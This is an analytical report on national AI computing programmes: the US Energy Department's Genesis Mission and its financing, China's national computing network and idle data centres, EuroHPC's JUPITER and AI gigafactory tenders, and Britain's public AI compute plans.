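Security requirements make the task even harder. The order requires the platform to meet federal standards on classified information, cybersecurity and the supply chain. Outside users must follow uniform rules on access to data, models and computers, including privacy and export-control law, and the department must vet them to "the highest standards". The department must also settle who owns inventions that come from AI-directed experiments. It will be hard to meet these demands and still give a university chemist quick access, since the same network is supposed to serve weapons laboratories and private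 companies. The design therefore includes "secure enclaves", closed areas for sensitive work. It also lists "risk ownership" as something the laboratories must agree on, presumably meaning who is responsible when one laboratory's user causes trouble on another's machine.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that a general platform for scientists and a set of tools for particular challenges are different projects, and that the department should decide which comes first. It also wants far fewer than 26 challenges, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal. The department's call for projects made the aims harder to follow, because it listed 21 topics that only partly match the 26 challenges. IFP expects resistance to shortening the list, since each laboratory has members of Congress who will defend its share.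 The example of the Exascale Computing Project supports IFP's argument. That project also served two dozen different applications, but everyone involved could say what would count as finishing.

### Machines that companies help to pay for

In October 2025, a month before Trump's order, the department announced two deals for AI computers at its laboratories. AMD would provide Lux at Oak Ridge, and Nvidia and Oracle would provide Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. A department official said that under the AMD deal, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and the laboratory would house the machines. Both sides would share the computing power, unlike with Frontier, whose suppliers received no share.

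The main attraction is speed. The department expected Lux in early 2026 and Equinox in the first half of that year, both within about eight months of the announcement, whereas Frontier took almost four years from contract to full opening. The partners save years by using chips already in production instead of designing new ones together. Skipping joint design matters little for AI work, which the chip companies already design for, but scientists who need 64-bit simulation stand to lose more.

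| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | How the department gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | Purchase | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel, HPE | Purchase | Running |
| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | HPE, Nvidia | Purchase | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | Partnership | Announced for early 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Partnership | Announced for first half of 2026 |
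| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Purchase | Announced for late 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Partnership | Planned |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | Purchase | Delivery planned for 2028 |

The table's dates for Lux and Equinox are the original targets set by the companies and the Department of Energy, and it is safer to count both machines as planned until a laboratory reports work done on them. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request published in spring 2026, still asked for money to deploy its AI supercomputers. Discovery will replace Frontier, which the department now plans to run for a sixth year.

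The same budget request sought $1.2 billion, about twice the price of Frontier, for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to buy supercomputers and equipment, improve buildings and run the machines. The companies said to be paying for the new machines therefore evidently cover only part of the cost, and the public pays at least for sites and operation.

Ownership is also less clear than with Frontier. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the field, lists Lux and Solstice as systems of Oracle's cloud division. This fits an arrangement in which a company keeps the machine and the government receives a share of its time, but the October announcements did not name a legal owner or specify each side's share. Half of a machine's time in exchange for a building and some electricity would be a good deal for a laboratory, but less so if the company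 could take its half at the busiest times or remove the chips when a better customer appeared.

Planned machines already inflate the department's computing figures. Idaho National Laboratory advertises more than 4 zettaflop/s (4,000 exaflop/s) of low-precision computing across the department, using about 230 megawatts. Machines now in use cannot account for this. El Capitan, the fastest, has a 16-bit peak of roughly 44 exaflop/s, about 1 percent of the total. Nvidia gave 2,200 exaflop/s for Solstice and Equinox combined, so these two would make up more than half. That is 20 petaflop/s for each of their 110,000 chips, a speed the chips reach only at 4-bit precision and with the sparsity shortcut.

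Solstice would still be a large machine for a government laboratory. Its 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would provide about as much 8-bit computing power as 230,000 H100s, or about 15 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. IFP doubts the department can keep up with companies that have invested more than $100 billion in AI data centres, and suggests it might do better as a coordinator that takes on risks others avoid.

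### Projects and partners in the first year

In March 2026, the department offered $293 million for research on the challenges. A Phase I award gives a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves a particular piece of research and measure by how much. A Phase II award gives a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years. The larger team must include a national laboratory, a company, and a university or other nonprofit, any of which can lead. The National Nuclear Security Administration handles the weapons and security challenges separately.

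Lockwood found it unusual that the call required industrial partners to sign binding commitments, when a letter of support had been enough before, and that the department advertised publicly for reviewers. He suspects it had to advertise because most of the usual reviewers had submitted proposals themselves.

The Department of Energy announced the first projects on 22 July at a summit in Washington. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) gives the number as nearly 300, while Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counted 278. Twelve Phase II awards worth $159 million followed in October, along with six more in Phase I, for a first-year total of 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the twelve Phase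 II projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device, a computer model that engineers can test in place of the device itself. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

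These are plans, and few results can exist yet. The twelve awards average more than $13 million each, so most of the 297 must be small Phase I trials. A nine-month trial that began soon after the July announcement would finish around April 2027. The department's own schedule is also tight. It planned to judge Phase I teams' progress at six months, but set 17 December 2026, less than five months after the summit, as the date for them to apply for Phase II. It warned that this date might change.

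Companies have promised substantial help. At the July summit, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which then had 41 members from industry, philanthropy and other nonprofits, in addition to the laboratories and weapons plants. Wilkinson reported that by November the consortium had around 70 participants and industry commitments to the whole mission had reached $2.5 billion. Burt, however, counts more than 340 members, including 142 universities, although the department said at the time that it was only beginning to bring universities in.

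Little of the $800 million appears to be cash. The department says it includes computing time, credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure and expertise as well as direct funding. Microsoft, for example, pledged $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million is for engineering and help with adoption. Credits normally cost a cloud company less than their face value, and researchers who build their work on one company's service may later have to pay to keep using it. The credits are still useful to a scientist who would otherwise wait months for time on Frontier.

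In return, according to IFP, members gain access to the department's data, expertise and facilities, and at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums with the department before the first awards. IFP supports the arrangement so long as government scientists learn from the companies and use their resources. It worries that the department could hand over money, data and knowledge and get little in exchange.

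### Where the money comes from

Trump's order contained no money, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that such an order cannot create any. Congress had already set aside some for similar purposes in a July 2025 budget law, which gave the Energy Department $150 million for civilian AI in science and another $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration. IFP found that most of the mission's other awards come from the department's regular budget. The $5 billion in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) consists of commitments by more than 15 agencies, and most of it presumably comes from their existing budgets.

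Lockwood argues that the department has simply relabelled its spending. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for Genesis, including $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for the models consortium. But the total also included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, an even older fusion experiment in San Diego. As he understands it, the $293 million offered in March came out of the research budgets of the department's programme offices, whose scientists then had to compete to win it back.

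Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former Fermilab physicist, calls this a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research. Wright answered at the June hearing that the mission takes nothing from the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research, because AI tools apply to every field. That does not answer Foster's question about who pays for the mission, since a particle physicist may well benefit from better AI tools and still lose the grant that would have paid for a detector.

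The 2027 budget request supports Foster's claim. The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Each total is the sum of the two lines.

| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| Office of AI and Quantum | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
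| Total | 8.25 | 8.34 | 8.53 |

The administration asked for almost the same total and moved $1.2 billion of it to the new AI office. According to figures from AAU, an association of American research universities, major research programmes in the Office of Science would have lost $890 million, or 34 percent, and every large discipline except fusion would have shrunk. Research grants in high-energy physics would have fallen by more than half. When the department first reorganised around AI in late 2025, Adrian Cho of the journal *Science* quoted an observer who feared for "the rest of science", and the request suggests that the fear was reasonable.

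Gil rejects the charge. At a House hearing in December 2025, he called the department's new offices "complementary" to basic research and denied any tension between them. A year into the mission, he again disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has some grounds. Congress did not cut the Office of Science in 2026, many of the challenges are in fields said to have lost out, including particle accelerators, materials and fusion, and physicists who use AI can apply for Genesis money for their research.

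The evidence so far supports both the critics' account of where the money comes from and Gil's claim that much of it stays in the same disciplines. Researchers whose work does not suit AI lose out. IFP notes that some fields lack the data or instruments to use AI, and urges the department to keep funding ideas outside the mission.

Congress has so far sided with the Office of Science. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, Wilkinson reported, and a Senate draft in November allowed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil told her that a lack of money was limiting the mission and that it could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. In early December 2026 the department was operating under a stopgap law, due to expire on the 11th, that held spending at 2026 levels, which were zero for the new AI office.

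## China: five-year plans, state telecoms firms and a national computing network

China's leaders set the direction of national computing in five-year plans, and companies pay for most of the machines. Planners in Beijing decide roughly where computing power should go, local governments compete to host it, and state telecoms firms and private companies build it. China has no agency like the U.S. Energy Department, which has its own laboratories and a budget that is voted on each year. China adds capacity very quickly under this system, but some of it has few customers.

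### From the party to the server hall

The Communist Party's Central Committee first issues recommendations for the next plan. The government then drafts an outline, which goes to the legislature, the National People's Congress, for adoption. The congress adopted the current plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the drafters followed the committee's recommendations, so the party had set the priorities before ministries wrote any rules. Many of the numbers in Chinese plans are less binding than they appear. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes the government's targets for AI adoption as signals to officials and firms about where to focus their effort.

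The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, turns these priorities into projects. The National Data Administration, a body under the NDRC, is responsible for the computing network. The industry ministry regulates the telecoms firms and publishes the national totals for computing capacity.

In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, along with water, power grids, telecoms, urban pipes and logistics, as Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports. The NDRC expects investment in the six networks and related fields to exceed 7 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) in 2026, according to People's Daily (2026). The government also wants this spending to raise domestic demand and steady the economy, which gives officials a reason to build computing centres even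 where few people need them.

Local governments provide land, power connections and subsidies. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year for computing and AI. This includes 50 million yuan for "computing vouchers", which customers can use to pay part of their bills. The city has also set up a 3-billion-yuan investment fund for computing and related industries.

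Three state telecoms firms, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, once had most of the data-centre market. They still own a third of national capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 facilities. The largest tenant is ByteDance, the private company that developed TikTok, which occupies about a fifth of national capacity, nearly all of it rented. Private landlords also deal directly with cities. In June 2026 one of them, GDS, agreed with Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia to invest more than 30 billion yuan there over five years (Economic Information Daily, *企业深化产业布局 算力网有望拉动4万亿元投资*, 2026).

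### The older supercomputing centres

China built national supercomputing centres long before it planned a network for AI. The science ministry began approving them in 2009, usually with a city or province sharing the cost, and they serve universities, industry and government. Their best-known machines are the Tianhe computers, designed by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and the Sunway computers, designed by a state research centre near Shanghai.

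Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, became the first Chinese supercomputer to lead the TOP500 list in November 2010. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, held first place from 2013 to 2015. Both relied on American chips, and in 2015 the US government blocked exports to four Chinese institutions linked to Tianhe-2, which stopped Intel from supplying an upgrade. In 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place using Chinese processors and kept it until the end of 2017.

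Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) says American sanctions pushed Chinese engineers to design their own systems. This can only be part of the explanation, because a Sunway machine in Jinan was already using Chinese processors in 2011, four years before the ban. The sanctions probably mattered more to the Tianhe line, whose designers had to replace Intel's accelerators with their own.

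No Chinese authority appears to have explained why the centres stopped reporting their machines in 2022, when they still had new ones. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award, for a quantum-circuit simulation on a new Sunway computer that was missing from the TOP500. In April of that year the US government had added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou to its export blacklist. Pilz and colleagues suspected that the centres feared sanctions, which fits the timing but remains an inference. It would also help explain why the Shenzhen centre was willing to submit LineShine in 2026, since it had already been on the blacklist for five years and risked less by disclosing a new machine.

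The older centres are now becoming part of the AI network, connected by a "National Supercomputing Internet". *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu, 2026) quotes an NDRC spokesman as saying that its main node, in Zhengzhou, runs 60,000 Chinese AI chips. Economic Information Daily puts the same site in the 100,000-chip class, which presumably refers to its planned size.

### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's computing customers are in the crowded east, while the west has more land, wind and sunshine. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" to move data centres west, where power is cheaper. It designated eight hub regions containing ten data-centre clusters. *From scale to strength* (Sun, 2026) lists the hubs as the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, Chengdu–Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

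By March 2026 the eight hubs had more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Construction has therefore become concentrated, but it has not necessarily moved west, because three of the hubs are the country's main eastern business regions.

Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls when the government approved it as a hub site in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 exaflop/s of computing capacity, and China Mobile and others expected to raise this above 200 by the end of 2026. Inner Mongolia has attracted even more companies, including Huawei, which has a site in Horinger. Xinhua reports that renewable electricity there costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and that outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year. Parts of the region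 are also close enough to Beijing for a signal to arrive within 5 milliseconds.

Officials have added three zones in which they plan computing and electricity together. At Zhongwei, in Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar plant began supplying a data-centre park in May 2026 without using the main grid. The plant is expected to generate 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of only about 110 megawatts, so the park also needs wind power, and probably the grid on calm nights.

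### How a job would travel

The national integrated computing power network is supposed to let customers use these distant machines without having to find them. For example, a company in Shanghai that wants to adapt an open-weight model to its own documents would tell a scheduling platform which chips it needs, how soon, and what it can pay. The platform would search for free machines and might choose a data centre in Qingyang. The company would send its software and data there over fibre-optic cable, the centre would run the job, and the company would receive the finished model and a bill.

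People's Daily points out that the network carries data and tasks rather than computing power itself, unlike the power grid to which officials often compare it. Most of the network's difficulties follow from this difference.

Delay is the least serious of these problems for AI. China Mobile's Hubei branch advertises a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the eight hubs, which a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice. Remote surgery needs a nearby machine, but film rendering and model training can tolerate longer delays. Moving large datasets is harder, because a petabyte takes more than nine days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Sun lists bandwidth between east and west among the problems China has not solved.

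The network also cannot easily combine many small centres into one large machine. Processors training a model with 100 billion weights exchange about 200 gigabytes of updates after each step, at 16 bits per weight, and a 100-gigabit-per-second line between two cities would need 16 seconds to carry them each time. Developers can exchange updates less often, though this takes extra effort or reduces quality, but a set of half-empty county centres is still a poor substitute for one large site.

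Computing time on one chip model is also not interchangeable with time on another. If the Shanghai company wrote its software for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and Qingyang has only Huawei chips free, its engineers must first adapt and retest the code. Sun says the expense of this work keeps China from using its computing capacity effectively. A national committee has issued nine technical documents to help different systems work together, but common rules for describing chips do not make software written for one chip run on another.

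Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the participants still had to work out whether they needed a single scheduling authority and how to share the gains. A city that subsidised a centre presumably wants its own firms to benefit and has little reason to give Beijing control without getting something in return.

So far the state monitors much more computing than it can direct. People's Daily reported in June that a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen monitored 1,370 exaflop/s, about 72 percent of China's AI capacity. The shared platform that Sun describes had gathered 163 exaflop/s from 149 providers by April, which would be less than a tenth of the national total. The two figures may be measured differently, but the gap is wide. By September the government's computing marketplace had more than 200 providers and 10,000 business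 users, according to Xinhua.

China's industry ministry put national AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflop/s in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. This is probably a 16-bit figure, because the growth rate implies 789 exaflop/s in June 2025, close to the 788 that a Chinese industry conference announced at 16 bits. If so, the total equals the capacity of about 2.2 million H100s, or one and a half times that of Colossus 2.

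### What the 15th Five-Year Plan asks for

The plan covers computing infrastructure in one paragraph, which gives no capacity target or funding figure. It calls for "orderly" construction concentrated in the hub clusters, though suitable regions elsewhere may expand moderately for uses that need a quick response. It also calls for national monitoring and scheduling, more use of renewable power, hardware and software under Chinese control, and feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters.

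The plan also encourages companies to lease computing machines and the state to buy computing services. A hospital or ministry, for example, would pay for hours in an existing data centre instead of building a server room. Unlike construction subsidies, both measures could bring customers to idle machines. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees this as a response to American export controls. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she argues that the state can do little to speed up chip engineering but can get more out of the chips the country already has.

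The plan promises small and medium-sized firms lower computing costs but does not state who will cover the difference. Local vouchers like Hohhot's are one method. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) mentions others, including "computing banks", which pool capacity, and "token packages". A token is roughly a word or part of one, and a package lets a firm buy a fixed amount of model use without renting chips. Such a package probably suits a small manufacturer better than a discount on a cluster that it has no engineers to run.

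### Two trillion yuan, then four

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (Singh, 2026), Reuters' account of the Bloomberg report, said the NDRC was among the agencies drafting the plan. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the centres, and at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. The talks were at an early stage and the details could change.

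Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), published the next day, traced the figure to January 2025, when the NDRC, the data administration and the industry ministry issued guidelines on data infrastructure. Officials projected at the time that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. Trivium called the sum "peanuts" because it comes to roughly $60 billion a year, while American hyperscalers were due to invest $760 billion in 2026.

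Trivium is right that the number was not new, but a matching total does not prove that the two plans are the same. Bloomberg described operators and a quota for Chinese technology, which a general investment projection need not include. The comparison with the hyperscalers is useful but uneven, because it sets one government-backed programme against everything the American companies spend, including on sites abroad. China's technology companies also spend heavily outside the programme. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $80 billion a year, excluding ByteDance, which spends more than any of them.

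At a press conference on 31 July, the NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi gave a larger figure, saying that the computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. According to Liu's report, he attributed the figure to unnamed "relevant institutions". He added that companies do most of the investing in computing, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The 4 trillion yuan is therefore an outside forecast of total investment, mostly by companies, and no ministry has promised to pay it. By late August, however, *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, was reporting the sum as something the NDRC had established, under a headline about investment opportunities.

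Without the institutions' method, it is hard to tell whether "new" means spending beyond what companies had already planned or any spending within the five years. The second seems more likely, since the big technology companies would cover much of the sum at their present rate of spending. Another 4 trillion yuan figure, from IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026), adds to the confusion. It is the most that State Grid, the main electricity network company, plans to invest over the same years.

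| Figure | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan (January 2025) | Officials' projection of total investment in data infrastructure | about $60 billion |
| 2 trillion yuan (June 2026) | Draft data-centre plan reported by Bloomberg | about $60 billion |
| 4 trillion yuan (July 2026) | Outside forecast of new direct investment in computing, mostly by companies | about $118 billion |
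| Up to 4 trillion yuan (April 2026) | State Grid's investment in electricity networks | about $118 billion |
| $760 billion | US hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 | $760 billion |

Even the larger computing figure is less than a sixth of the American one. Among the state telecoms firms, China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in its computing network in the first half of 2026, up 71 percent, and China Unicom planned to invest at least 17.5 billion yuan over the full year. At that rate, the two would invest about 50 billion yuan a year. Tencent's capital spending, mainly on data centres and GPU clusters, was 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter. If state firms are to run most of a 2-trillion-yuan network, they will have to spend far more than they do now or operate centres that others have paid for.

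### Idle chips and the attempts to fill them

China's local governments have built many computing centres before finding customers. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that officials in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in July 2026. Jiashan county, near Shanghai, opened the first 15 exaflop/s, half the planned capacity, of a 5-billion-yuan centre. Local officials said the centre would process data faster than traditional American supercomputers. That is true only if they compared its AI speed with the American machines' 64-bit speed, because El Capitan's 16-bit peak is well above the 30 exaflop/s planned for the finished centre.

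By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). The article blames this build-up on higher officials judging local officials by money invested, server racks installed and peak speed, while potential customers care about the hourly price of a chip and how reliably it works. Cities make the problem worse by copying one another, with 119 of the country's 293 prefecture-level cities naming AI as a priority in their own five-year plans.

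Estimates of how much of this capacity is idle vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) disputes a widely shared JPMorgan figure that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centres might be idle, because the figure mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. The article lists five meanings of "utilisation": whether racks contain machines, whether the machines are switched on, how busy the chips are, how much of their work advances a training run, and whether anyone pays. At one centre in western China, fewer than half the racks had machines in them, and those machines were less than 30 percent busy, so less than 15 percent of the centre's full capacity was in use.

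Huxiu cites a national estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, that AI centres supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. A research institute at Inspur, a server maker, put average use at about 30 percent. The two estimates are close, but CAICT's probably does not cover the whole country. A chip that is available all year provides 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion hours equals about 430,000 chips, far fewer than China must have to reach its official capacity. The chips left out of the estimate may well include the big companies' own clusters, which are busier. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost no chip in his company's cloud is idle.

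Schaefer cites a different CAICT estimate, which puts "cloud utilization" at 28 percent in China and about 60 percent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state firms and agencies that keep their own servers instead of using a cloud company's. The figure therefore seems to measure how much computing has moved to the cloud, rather than how busy the chips are. China's lower figure is still evidence of inefficiency, since a cloud company can share one machine among many customers, but it does not show that 72 percent of China's computing power is wasted.

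Everlyn and colleagues reject the view that China's data centres stand empty. They expect the country to have more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, against 56 in the United States, and find AI capacity scarce even though overall vacancy is high. This is partly because developers built many of the older centres for small customers who rented a few racks each, and these buildings are poorly suited to large AI clusters. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, likewise finds shortages of advanced computing alongside idle machines of lower quality. The evidence for both shortages and idle capacity is strong enough that a single national idle rate has little meaning.

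The government has responded by trying to control where centres go and finding users for existing ones. The call for orderly construction gives Beijing grounds to refuse badly placed projects, though the announcements from Shatian and Jiashan came months after the plan. The scheduling platforms should help when the only obstacle is that a customer and a suitable chip are in different cities. The most impressive claim comes from Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at the subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon that runs the Zhengzhou node. He says in *织就算力一张网* (2026) that better scheduling raised use across its network from under 50 percent to full load. He has an interest in the result and does not say which kind of utilisation he means.

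Speakers at an industry meeting in Shanghai in November 2026 still described the problem as unsolved. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, of a Shanghai network company, as saying that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". He said machines sit idle at night because providers charge no less for those hours. Lower night rates could fix this without new chips. He also wants to judge centres by the number of days between a signed contract and a customer's first stable job, which local officials would find much harder to inflate than a count of racks.

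## Europe, Britain and other states: pooled and partial programmes

Few governments outside the United States and China can pay for both a leading supercomputer and a large AI data centre. EU countries pool their money to buy shared machines, and Britain builds its own smaller ones. Many other states pay for one part of a programme, such as a language model or subsidised chip rental, and rely on companies for the rest.

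### How EuroHPC bought JUPITER

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking of the EU and the participating countries. To buy JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, it first invited sites to apply as hosts. Each applicant needed a written promise from a government to pay its share of the cost of buying and running the machine. Independent experts compared the sites' buildings, power supply, cooling and experience, and in June 2022 the governing board chose the research centre at Jülich, in western Germany.

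JUPITER's budget was €500 million, including about six years of operation. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC signed the main contract with the French firm Eviden and the German firm ParTec in October 2023, and the machine reached one exaflop/s on the HPL benchmark two years later. EuroHPC owns JUPITER and Jülich runs it. Because the EU paid half, EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time to applicants from all its participating countries, and Germany allocates the other half through its own competitions.

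Germany therefore got an exascale computer, JUPITER, for half the price, and researchers in small countries can use a machine that their own governments could not have bought. But nearly all of JUPITER's speed comes from about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A smaller section is meant to use the French company SiPearl's Rhea1 processor, which is years behind schedule.

JUPITER was still in the world's top ten in November 2026. EuroHPC JU expects Europe's second exascale computer, Alice Recoque in France, to arrive in 2027 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026), but a EuroHPC press release in July had already listed it as deployed.

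### From AI factories to gigafactories

AI factories add support staff, and often new AI machines, to EuroHPC's supercomputing centres. A start-up that has never used a supercomputer can get free help with preparing its data and adapting a model. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 19 factories and 13 "antennas", smaller offices that connect their countries to a factory elsewhere. Some factories specialise. 1HealthAI, in north-western Spain, has a budget of $97 million for a planned computer and services in human, animal and environmental health.

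AI gigafactories, which an EU law of January 2026 added to EuroHPC's tasks, are financed differently. Companies will build and finance the sites, while EuroHPC and national governments promise in advance to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets the minimum sizes relative to JUPITER, which it rates at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The call has two lots, and each project has two phases. The funding figures come from *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform that gives an outdated deadline.

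| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Capacity in phase one | at least JUPITER's | up to twice JUPITER's |
| Minimum capacity in phase two (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

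If EuroHPC awards all seven projects, the EU's share of phase one will be €1 billion, which its current budget covers. The €4 billion for phase two depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, which it has not yet adopted (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them. If the EU buys the maximum and governments match it exactly, public customers cover about a third of that cost, and the operators have to find other customers for the rest.

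The call for AI gigafactory consortia opened on 30 July 2026, and 18 EU countries had signed up to buy computing time. Lot 2 closed on 3 December. In November EuroHPC gave Lot 1 bidders another two months so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). EuroHPC originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, or by the second half of 2028. The later deadline could delay Lot 1.

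Several groups of companies have proposed AI gigafactories. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes AION, a consortium led by the French cloud company Scaleway, which proposed a 200-megawatt site with computing power equal to more than 288,000 H100s. That is nearly three times the Lot 2 minimum. The site would cost $10 billion, of which the EU would pay at most little more than a tenth. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The rules require at least one site in such a group to reach the full minimum size by itself, which avoids the difficulty of training one large model across several cities. EU companies or citizens must also control the lead partner, so Nscale, a British company, could supply computing but probably could not lead the bid.

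Finding customers may be as hard in Europe as it is in western China. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, has set conditions for building a gigafactory because he thinks the tender promises too little use. He may be bargaining for better terms. But his company is doubling the number of chips at its sold-out AI data centre in Munich, so he evidently sees demand for AI computing in general.

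EuroHPC's tender requires the core of each gigafactory site to be free of foreign legal control, with all its data stored and processed in the EU. But it weakens the project's purpose by letting foreign hyperscalers become large early customers, and the services they sell from the site may fall outside these conditions. Open Future, a digital-policy think tank, objects that the firms most able to fill a gigafactory are the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Bidders that would rely on a few large customers at first must present a time-limited plan for adding a wider range of European ones. EuroHPC will have to judge whether these plans are credible before the European customers exist.

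Even the complete programme would be small by American standards. Seven gigafactories at their minimum final size would have a total of 600,000 H100-equivalents, about two-fifths of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Britain's route

Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024 and has one of its antennas, but it pays for its main machines itself. Britain's AI Research Resource is a pool of public AI computers that researchers and start-ups can apply to use. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

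The British government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of national AI capability by two University of Surrey researchers, reports that public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflop/s within a year of January 2025. The higher figure matches the 8-bit speed of Isambard-AI's chips with the sparsity shortcut, so the real peak for most work is about half that. The 2030 target of 420 exaflop/s, measured the same way, is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s, or roughly one large EU gigafactory.

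In June 2026 the British government published an AI Hardware Plan worth £1.1 billion, of which £750 million is for a national supercomputer planned for 2030. Ministers had promised Edinburgh the same sum for a supercomputer in June 2025, after cancelling an exascale computer there in 2024, so this may be the same machine. If it is, the new money in the plan is closer to £350 million.

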